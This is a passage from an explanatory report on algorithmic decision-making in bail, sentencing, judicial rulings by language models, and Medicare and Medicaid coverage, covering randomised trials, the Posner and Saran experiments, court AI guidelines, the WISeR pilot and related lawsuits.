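The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare courts before and after a reform, so other changes might have affected the results. Kosuke Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first real-world trial of its kind to give judges algorithmic risk scores. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, the simple points system whose recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions. The judge saw the assessment in a random selection of cases before deciding whether to require cash bail, and decided the rest without it.

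The researchers could not observe what people given cash bail would have done if released on a promise to return. Randomisation still allowed them to compare the group whose judge saw the score with the group whose judge did not. Suppose 70 of every 100 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released this way. If the judge releases 50 of those 70 without the score and 53 with it, the score has prevented three needless demands for cash bail per 100 people. Researchers can calculate that difference without knowing that the total is 70.

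The interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendations in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not change the overall rate of wrong decisions, where "wrong" refers only to missed court dates and new crimes. The data come from one county and one rather crude tool, so a better model might do more good.

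### When the judge is biased too

Supporters of scores can fairly reply that unaided judges are not neutral. In New York, Arnold and colleagues traced most of the racial gap in release to judges' own decisions. They found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, which means using race to guess at risk. A score with unequal error rates could still be fairer than the judge it replaced.

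Courts usually give the score to a judge, who still makes the decision. According to The Intercept, Albright found in 2019 that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Racial disparities grew there after the reform, although Stevenson and Doleac attribute this largely to some regions adopting the recommendations more than others. A lenient recommendation may therefore help white defendants most, even if everyone is scored the same way.

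In Virginia, racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they widened in the courts that responded most to the score. In those courts, Black defendants' sentences grew about 17 percent longer relative to white defendants' sentences, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. An audit of the checklist alone would have missed this harsher treatment. Virginia dropped employment and marital status from the checklist in 2013, but Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities afterwards.

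Strict use of the score might have increased racial disparity only slightly, because judges were already harsher towards Black defendants before they had scores. But it would have made things worse for young defendants, because judges had used their discretion to treat them much less harshly than the score would have.

### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

Risk scores remain common despite these results. Albright (April 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found algorithms somewhere in every state's criminal justice system, and reports that more than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment. Stevenson and Doleac counted 28 states using risk assessments at sentencing in 2019, and at least seven more where some counties did. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) shows how much the rules vary. Colorado's law, for example, applies specifically to sex offenders.

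Legal challenges have done little to restrict risk scores. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, which left Wisconsin's limits and warnings in place. Defendants still struggle to contest a commercial score whose formula they can't see, while anyone can recalculate a score from a public checklist and dispute the points it assigns.

Researchers are still testing whether even the public tools help. *Triage Score* (2026) presents a new randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, this time in Utah. The researchers recorded all the information the judges had when they decided, which makes it easier to estimate what would happen if the judge decided alone, decided with the score, or did not decide at all. They also use the results to look for ways to improve the assessment, which courts have used for years.

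## How do language models judge legal cases compared with human judges?

Unlike a risk score, which only gives a judge a number, a large language model can read both sides' briefs, choose an outcome and write the ruling. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have compared such rulings with those of real judges. Twice, they gave one of OpenAI's models a case that other researchers had given to American federal judges. Invented cases work better for this comparison because the outcome of a real case may be in a model's training data.

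### A war crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published the first of the original experiments in 2016. They adapted the appeal of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting Bosnian Serb forces. The deciding question in the appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes, or only that he knowingly gave substantial help. Thirty-one federal judges each had an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction.

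Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent (an earlier ruling) and the defendant in the case they gave judges. The precedent held that specific direction was either unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, or necessary, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A defendant's behaviour after a war shouldn't affect a ruling on whether he aided crimes during it, so Spamann and Klöhn treated sympathy for him as legally irrelevant. They later gave the same case to 91 law students.

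In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it to GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. Because all 100 rulings came from one model, they show how consistent that model is rather than how much 100 different judges would vary. The table gives approximate rates, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges upholding conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
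|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges were much harder on Vuković than on Horvat, and they upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured reversal than when it didn't. The students and GPT-4o responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character. But GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured reversal, perhaps because most appeals in its training data fail. That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the precedent was persuasive rather than binding.

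Nearly all of the judges' apparent sympathy comes from the first row of the table. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so that row reflects only a few judges' decisions, although the effect was statistically significant. Horvat and Vuković differed in nationality as well as remorse, so some of the apparent compassion for a repentant man could be prejudice against Serbs.

Neither the judges nor GPT-4o mentioned sympathy when explaining their decisions. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 percent of its explanations, compared with 61 percent of the judges'. Three judges voted to reverse even though their own reasoning pointed towards upholding the conviction. GPT-4o made no such mistakes, but unlike the judges, it had no deadline.

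Posner and Saran repeated the test with other models and settings, and in 12 of 14 runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout and, at one setting, GPT-4.1 were more lenient towards Horvat, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was once harsher towards him. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it could process only summaries of the longest documents. This seems doubtful because they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

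### A road accident

The second case was more ordinary, since few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal. Daniel Klerman and Spamann gave it to 61 federal judges and published the results in 2024. A passenger was severely injured when her friend crashed the car, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she would receive the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Each judge had to decide which state's law applied.

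Which law applied depended on where the court was. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They varied the court, the location of the accident, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer.

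In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions 25 times. It reached the legally correct result all 200 times, while the judges had done so 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

The judges seem to have disliked the cap itself. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, although Klerman and Spamann thought the law required it in 46 percent. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, whatever sort of person she was. That view is common among American judges. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down such caps, including the Kansas court in 2019, after the experiment.

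The 52 percent figure also depends on what Klerman and Spamann counted as correct. Under South Dakota's standard, courts consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Klerman and Spamann counted this as an error, but Posner and Saran aren't sure that it was. If each version of the case has equal weight, the judges reached the designated answer about 77 percent of the time in Wyoming and 45 percent in South Dakota. Much of their poor score therefore comes from South Dakota, where the right answer is debatable. Even so, they departed from Wyoming's clear rule nearly a quarter of the time, while GPT-5 never did.

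Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 percent and GPT-4o 90 percent. Two smaller reasoning models, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick, scored 79 and 75 percent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' home state every time, so it was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. No model favoured the more sympathetic party, but GPT-4o and both Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges had. A model's rulings can therefore show a preference for full compensation, although those of the two most accurate models did not.

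### Equity, mercy and favouritism

These results offer only limited support for the common claim that machines can't judge because they lack compassion. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave little or no weight to facts that the researchers chose because they shouldn't matter, and a compassionate human might do the same. The war crimes appeal was also about guilt, while courts more often consider remorse when sentencing, and neither experiment involved sentencing.

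Aristotle's account of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10) gives a more precise test. He argues that laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement can be right in every case. The lawmaker provides for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. When it is, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if present. Aristotle compares this to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. He considers equity a kind of justice that improves on strict law where the law's generality makes it fail.

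By this test, the judges in the two experiments were mostly not practising equity. Legislators writing a war crimes statute would be unlikely to exempt a commander because he later joined a reconciliation commission. Kansas adopted its cap to limit large awards, so its legislature hadn't overlooked people with serious injuries. A judge who avoided the cap may have been morally right, but was disagreeing with the law rather than filling a gap in it. Neither experiment tested a model's sense of equity, which would require a case in which the rule defeats its own purpose, such as a ban on vehicles in a park when an ambulance has to reach an injured walker.

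Mercy goes further than equity, because it means treating people less harshly than the law would justify. In *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), written with Jean Hampton, the philosopher Jeffrie Murphy argued that leniency is just careful justice if it responds to something that makes an offender less blameworthy. If it goes beyond that, the judge neglects a duty to do justice and gives one offender a benefit that similar offenders don't receive. A judge acts on behalf of everyone else, and so isn't free to be merciful in the way a creditor is free to forgive a debt.

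Martha Nussbaum defended mercy in her 1993 essay *Equity and Mercy*, arguing that someone who follows an offender's life in detail, as a reader follows a character in a novel, will often see obstacles and pressures that make a harsh response inappropriate. In her view, mercy and equity both come from this attention to particulars. Particularists, who doubt that moral reasons have fixed weights, would add that nobody could list all those particulars in advance.

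Nussbaum's argument supports considering a person's history, which is different from favouring likeable people. The judges who favoured Horvat gave no reason, so it is impossible to tell whether they would have done the same for a repentant Serb. Virginia's judges had a better case for being lenient with young defendants, because immaturity reduces blame and that argument applies to every young person. Mercy is easier to distinguish from favouritism when the judge can give a reason for it and apply the same reason to other defendants.

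### Is the model a better judge?

On one reading, the models were fairer than the judges. Horvat and Vuković had done the same things and were entitled to have the law applied to them in the same way, and GPT-4o came much closer to doing this than the judges did. In the accident case, two people with identical injuries could receive $750,000 or $250,000 depending on the judge. With GPT-5, each would have known what to expect, and a lawyer could have advised them to settle without a trial.

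Posner and Saran lean toward the opposite view, that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals. They argue that it decided much as law students did, and that hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. This inference is weak, because students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact and still be much worse at running a trial or assessing a witness.

Their appeal to legal realism is more persuasive. Legal realists hold that judges are influenced by morality and policy as well as by rules, and many think this is often good. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who bend a rule to avoid an absurd or cruel result help keep the law acceptable to the public. On this view, GPT-5's perfect score is worrying, because a court that always followed the formal law would enforce bad laws as reliably as good ones.

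Judges can object to a bad law openly or quietly. A judge who avoids the damages cap by stretching the choice-of-law standard helps one plaintiff, but the next may not get the same help. The Kansas Supreme Court struck the cap down for everybody and gave reasons that others could criticise. A legal system that used a model for routine cases could still correct bad laws openly, provided that somebody noticed which lawful results were unjust. GPT-5's opinions would not have helped much with this, because they rarely mentioned how much money the cap would cost the plaintiff, and most of the judges' opinions didn't mention it either.

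GPT-5 chose the parties' home state in all 100 of its South Dakota rulings, although the standard arguably allows another answer. When human judges disagree about a vague standard, appeal courts can choose between their competing arguments, and the law develops partly in this way. If one model decided every case, its first interpretation could become the law without anyone arguing for the alternative.

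### Instructing a model to be lenient

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o more compassionate in the war crimes case by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o then mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as no answer to the charges, and it upheld convictions more often than before. The instruction also removed the effect of precedent. Asking about the defendant's remorse instead made no significant difference.

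They also asked the model to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version, so it failed to predict the judges' leniency towards Horvat or their severity towards Vuković.

Posner and Saran next gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion to survive. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse Horvat's conviction, two would uphold it and one would be unable to decide. But when the researchers told it to decide the case using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it wrote about the realities of modern warfare and reached the same result.

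The defendant's character measurably affected GPT-4o's answers under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of ruling as a judge. Posner and Saran report that the model was then more likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the effect in human judges. They nevertheless say that the influence of the defendant's character brought the model closer to the judges.

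GPT-5 was equally hard to influence. In a separate run of the accident case, Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy directly, and it still reached the designated answer every time. They suggest this may be because models learn from published opinions and textbooks, in which judges claim only to apply the law, or because developers trained the models to respect legal rules. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Posner and Saran didn't try further training, which might change a model's behaviour more than a prompt does. They also didn't try writing grounds for leniency into the law itself, which might work better because the models responded strongly to legal materials.

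### The duty to give reasons

Even a model that was lenient in the right cases would face the objection that a human judge must explain the decision. Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, makes this objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court may bind the losing side only if a human judge has written, and can defend, reasons that are specific to the case and open to challenge. Statistical systems, however accurate overall, produce correlations, and a correlation is not a reason why a particular person should lose. He concludes that software may support a judge's reasoning but not replace it.

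The point about correlations applies much more to a risk score than to a language model's opinion. In one version of the accident case, GPT-5 wrote that both people had lived in Nebraska, that their relationship was centred there, and that the driver's later move to South Dakota was irrelevant. It also distinguished a precedent that his lawyers had cited. A losing party could contest each of these steps on appeal.

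A defender of De Oliveira could reply that the written reasons may not have produced the ruling. When GPT-4o attempted legal realism, its reasons changed but the outcome did not, which supports this suspicion. But human judges have the same problem. In the war crimes case, the defendant's character apparently influenced them, though none of them wrote that it had.

The argument is therefore stronger if it rests on how writing helps the judge reason. Judges who have to set out their reasons may discover that those reasons don't support the result they intended, and change it. They can easily skip that step when they sign a finished draft, even an excellent one. This is a good reason for judges to do their own reasoning in difficult cases, but a less convincing one for routine rulings that a clerk would have drafted anyway.

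### What courts allowed in 2026

Many judges already use these tools for smaller tasks. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) describes a survey of 502 randomly selected American federal judges, 112 of whom replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it every week. Legal research was the most common use, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026). Because so few judges replied, the true figures could be quite different.

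It is less clear how many opinions AI has helped to write. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis of federal court opinions that used AI-text detectors. But a detector can only estimate whether a model wrote or heavily edited a passage, and can't show whether the judge had decided the case before using the model.

A litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, claiming that she had let AI decide his case entirely. He argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits should not apply. In August 2026 the federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case, *Phillips v. Parlade*. She held that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and that immunity covers it even if the allegation is true, which nobody has established. The law professor Eugene Volokh explains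 in Reason that a litigant can still raise such a complaint in a state appeal or disciplinary proceedings.

Quebec's courts have been stricter about delegation. In April 2026 the province's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent precedents. The Tribune's *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports the court's view that an arbitrator could not delegate the decision to anyone, least of all a language model. The courts then issued joint guidelines for judges, described in CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026). Judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, or to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. The guidelines state that AI "possesses neither judgment nor conscience" and that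 no error can be blamed on the tool.

Some Indian courts are stricter. The Gujarat High Court barred judges from using AI to decide cases or prepare judgments (Prasad, 2026, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*). The Punjab and Haryana High Court also barred its use for legal research, according to News Arena India.

The Supreme Court of India's national draft, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), is more favourable to AI. It would encourage courts to use AI for tasks such as translation and research, but forbid judgments based on AI alone. It would ban risk scores, including for bail, yet allow AI advice on sentencing if a judge evaluates it independently, although both could influence how long someone spends in prison. The draft would also bar unexplainable systems from decisions that affect liberty.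 But it defines explainability as the capacity to give a comprehensible account of how the system reached its output, and a language model can produce such an account even when it is inaccurate.

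## What happens when algorithms decide who gets medical care?

Medicine, like law, mixes questions of fact with questions about what people are owed. Diagnosis is mostly a question of fact, and AI systems now often outperform physicians at diagnosing simulated cases. Doctors who rely on these systems may lose some skill, but patients benefit from a correct diagnosis.

Medical facts alone don't determine whether an insurer should pay for a treatment. Suppose doctors know which nerve is causing a woman's back pain, and that an injection has a 40 percent chance of relieving it for three months. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough benefit to justify spending other people's taxes or premiums. Insurers ask whether a treatment is "medically necessary", which sounds like a medical fact but includes this value judgement. As with liver allocation and the software that predicted cost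 instead of illness, a formula can settle the question without anyone discussing it.

### Prior approval in Medicare

Medicare is the US federal health insurance scheme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Some members choose private Medicare Advantage plans, which often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before giving a treatment. Original Medicare, which the government runs itself, almost never required this.

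In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot of prior approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot is called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites an estimate that the pilot affects 6.4 million people, nearly one in five members of original Medicare.

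The treatments planned for the first year included steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of neck vertebrae, some keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), the agency looked for treatments that were costly or common, already had published coverage rules, and were known or likely sources of waste. It tried to leave out treatments whose delay could endanger the patient.

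A doctor sends the request and the patient's records to a private technology company, which compares them with Medicare's existing rules and may use AI to do so. The company can approve a request without human review, but a clinician must review every refusal. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

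### What a refusal is worth

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare doesn't spend. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* explains the calculation, which in simplified form is:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × *q*

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends on the treatment in that area, *d* is the share of claims for it that Medicare already refused as unnecessary in 2025, and *q* adjusts for the company's accuracy and speed. The company earns nothing for an approval, but if *B* is $800, *d* is 5 percent and *q* is 1, it earns $190 for a refusal.

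CMS has tried to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Under its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. The company can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment, and it bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the pilot.

How well this safeguard works depends on how often people give up. If 30 percent of wrongly refused patients never got the decision reversed, a wrong refusal would earn the company $57 on average, before the cost of resubmissions and any penalties. If doctors got every wrong refusal reversed, the company would lose money on each one. The safeguard is therefore weakest for patients whose clinics lack the staff to keep resubmitting.

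When the company refuses a request, the patient can't appeal until they have had the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim. Someone who can't risk having to pay for the treatment may therefore never be able to appeal. Companies may also refuse requests that contain technical errors, so a refusal doesn't always mean that anyone thought the treatment unnecessary.

### Delays and the regulator's letters

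Much of the evidence about the pilot's first months comes from a lawsuit that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed against CMS in March 2026 to obtain its records. In September, the group published about 1,000 pages, which Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes as evidence of widespread delays and denials, and reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced more than 800 further pages in October. The lawsuit revealed 5,944 denials and a wait of 83 days, according to Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*.

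The October records include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, quotes from them:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them 23 days old.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters to doctors or patients.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned whether its pattern of denials followed the pilot's rules.
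- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had not opened its online portal even after CMS gave it an extra month. CMS threatened to withhold its pay.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined the pilot about a month late, and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. The records include no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

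These failures delayed care regardless of how good the AI was. An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval of procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drove two and a half hours for a regular spinal injection. The clinic told him he now needed approval, so he had to make the trip again about a month later.

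Hanson points out that the letters don't show that anyone lost necessary care, or how individual patients fared. The total number of denials doesn't show this either. Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denials, along with a sample of approvals, to find out how many denials were wrong. To find out whether the AI was responsible, they would also need to know what it had recommended in each case and whether the company's clinician had agreed. A clinician who reviews a denial may study the whole file or sign it off quickly.

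### Who has the power to refuse?

In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that its notice announcing the pilot was only guidance and that Medicare's coverage rules had not changed.

In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), GAO replied that changing who applies a rule can change the result. Regional contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the technology companies' decisions. GAO therefore concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Unlike the contractors, who are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, the companies earn more when Medicare pays for less care. GAO was assessing the pilot's possible effects and said that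 its actual effect on coverage was still unclear.

Applying existing rules can require judgement, even when an algorithm does it. For example, whether a patient has tried other treatments "adequately" may be open to interpretation, and two reviewers can read the same rule and file differently. The reviewer's incentives matter most in these borderline cases.

### The case for refusing some treatments

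Doctors also have an incentive to provide more care, because Original Medicare pays them for each service. Before the WISeR pilot, contractors manually reviewed less than 1 percent of claims. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, is highly critical of WISeR but acknowledges the argument that paying for each service can encourage doctors to order too much.

CMS cites estimates that about a quarter of American health spending is wasteful, and that original Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. A patient who has an unnecessary operation also takes on its risks for little or no benefit. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, notes that prior approval could steer patients away from such treatments, though it could also delay necessary ones.

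Some evidence suggests that prior approval can save money safely. When Medicare introduced it for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips, an evaluation found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. But reviewers in that scheme did not earn a share of the savings, and an ambulance trip is quite different from treatment for severe pain.

The first study of WISeR, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, compared the six states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that use of spinal injections was 15 percent lower than expected over the first six months, and use of other targeted treatments was about 20 percent lower. Use of treatments that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, so prior approval probably caused most of the fall.

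*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives raw figures from the study, in which injections fell by only 7 percent in the pilot states but rose by 14 percent elsewhere. Much of the effect was therefore growth that didn't happen in the pilot states. The reduction in injections also shrank from about 21 percent in the first three months to 9 percent in the next three, perhaps because the companies had fixed early problems or doctors had learned what to write. In *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026), Barnett warned that the extra paperwork might change relatively little about who gets care.

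Neprash said the study could not establish whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Use could have fallen because companies correctly refused useless injections, because they wrongly refused useful ones, or because doctors stopped asking. Medicare saves the same amount in each case, so the savings alone can't show whether the pilot is working.

Congress has not settled the pilot's future. In June a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up a repeal. The temporary funding law that kept the pilot going expires on December 11, 2026, so the next spending bill could end the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and a House Democratic task force has recommended abolishing the pilot. But CMS has said it may add more treatments and regions.

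### The nH Predict lawsuit

Private insurers have used algorithms in coverage decisions for longer. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. nH Predict estimates how long a patient leaving hospital will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing them with earlier patients.

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in a fall. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, although he was still very weak, and his family spent roughly $150,000 on care over the following year. The families allege that UnitedHealth replaced doctors' judgement with nH Predict's estimates of how long patients would need care,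 and pressed employees to keep stays close to those estimates. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that medical directors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria.

If the allegation is true, the tool could be very accurate and still harm many patients. Suppose it correctly predicts that half of all patients like Lokken will need more than 20 days of care. An insurer that stopped paying on day 20 would cut off half of them too early. As with COMPAS scores, an accurate forecast for a group isn't enough to decide an individual case.

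In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to continue, since UnitedHealth had stated in its documents that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans denied 22.7 percent of requests for post-hospital care in 2022, up from 10.9 percent in 2020. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that nH Predict caused the change or that the additional denials were wrong.

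### What successful appeals can show

The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 percent, because more than nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. News reports often repeat this figure, but it doesn't follow from the evidence. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of wrong decisions among denials that nobody appealed. If every successful appeal corrects a mistake, and every failed one was rightly denied, then:

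error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

According to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Any number of the other 99,800 denials could be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, in which case the true rate would be well below 90 percent. But very ill patients, and those without relatives to help them, may not appeal even when their case is strong. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given what was in the file.

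A high reversal rate is still a serious warning, and an insurer that sees one should check a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. Insurers also can't treat a low number of appeals as evidence that their denials were right.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how much home care each person would get. The state's Medicaid programme, which serves people with low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people wash, dress, eat and get out of bed. Before the algorithm, nurses visited each person and set the number of hours using their own judgement.

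In 2016 the state began using an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. A nurse still asked each person a long list of questions, but the algorithm used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups. The state set a fixed number of hours of care for each group, and the nurse could no longer change it. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help with most daily tasks, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

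Officials argued that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs, which is a fair concern. But the algorithm only sorted people into groups and could not determine how many hours of help each person in a group should have. The size of the cuts was a choice about policy and money, since the state could have removed the inconsistency between nurses while giving everybody more hours.

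The software also failed to count cerebral palsy properly, which wrongly reduced some people's hours. The error emerged during the litigation. Neither those affected nor their nurses could easily have found it, because nobody had explained to them how the calculation worked.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several people whose hours of care had fallen. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on them. In 2018 a county judge struck down the rule that had introduced it, because the state had not properly notified the public of the change or invited comments. The ruling was about procedure, so Arkansas could still adopt an algorithm if it followed the correct steps. Still, proper notice would have allowed disabled people to object before their care was reduced.

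### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't say whether they want a ventilator or an operation. If they left no clear instructions, doctors usually ask a close relative what the patient would have chosen. This standard is called substituted judgement. The relative is supposed to set aside what they want for the patient and what they would want for themselves.

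Relatives find it difficult to predict what treatment a patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want, usually in imagined situations, and relatives separately predicted their answers. The relatives were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them to make decisions or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

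Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and record characteristics such as their age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure here. If 70 percent of people would refuse a ventilator in a certain situation, a rule that always predicts refusal would be right 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than the relatives in the review, but wrong about every patient who wanted the ventilator. A relative who is right less often overall may be much better at recognising that a patient is unusual. The mistakes aren't equally bad either, since wrongly predicting refusal may end a life the patient wanted to continue, while wrongly predicting acceptance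 may prolong one against the patient's will.

Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would train a large language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions, then use it to predict what that patient would choose. They argue that this respects patients' autonomy better than a forecast based on age or religion, because it draws on patients' own values and reasons.

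The proposal also has problems. People often write to impress friends or win arguments, and few write much about whether they would want a ventilator. Someone who wrote at 40 that they would rather die than depend on others may feel differently at 75. Researchers can ask healthy volunteers whether a model has predicted their choices correctly, but they can't ask a patient who never wakes up. Good results with volunteers would therefore be only indirect evidence that the model works for such patients.

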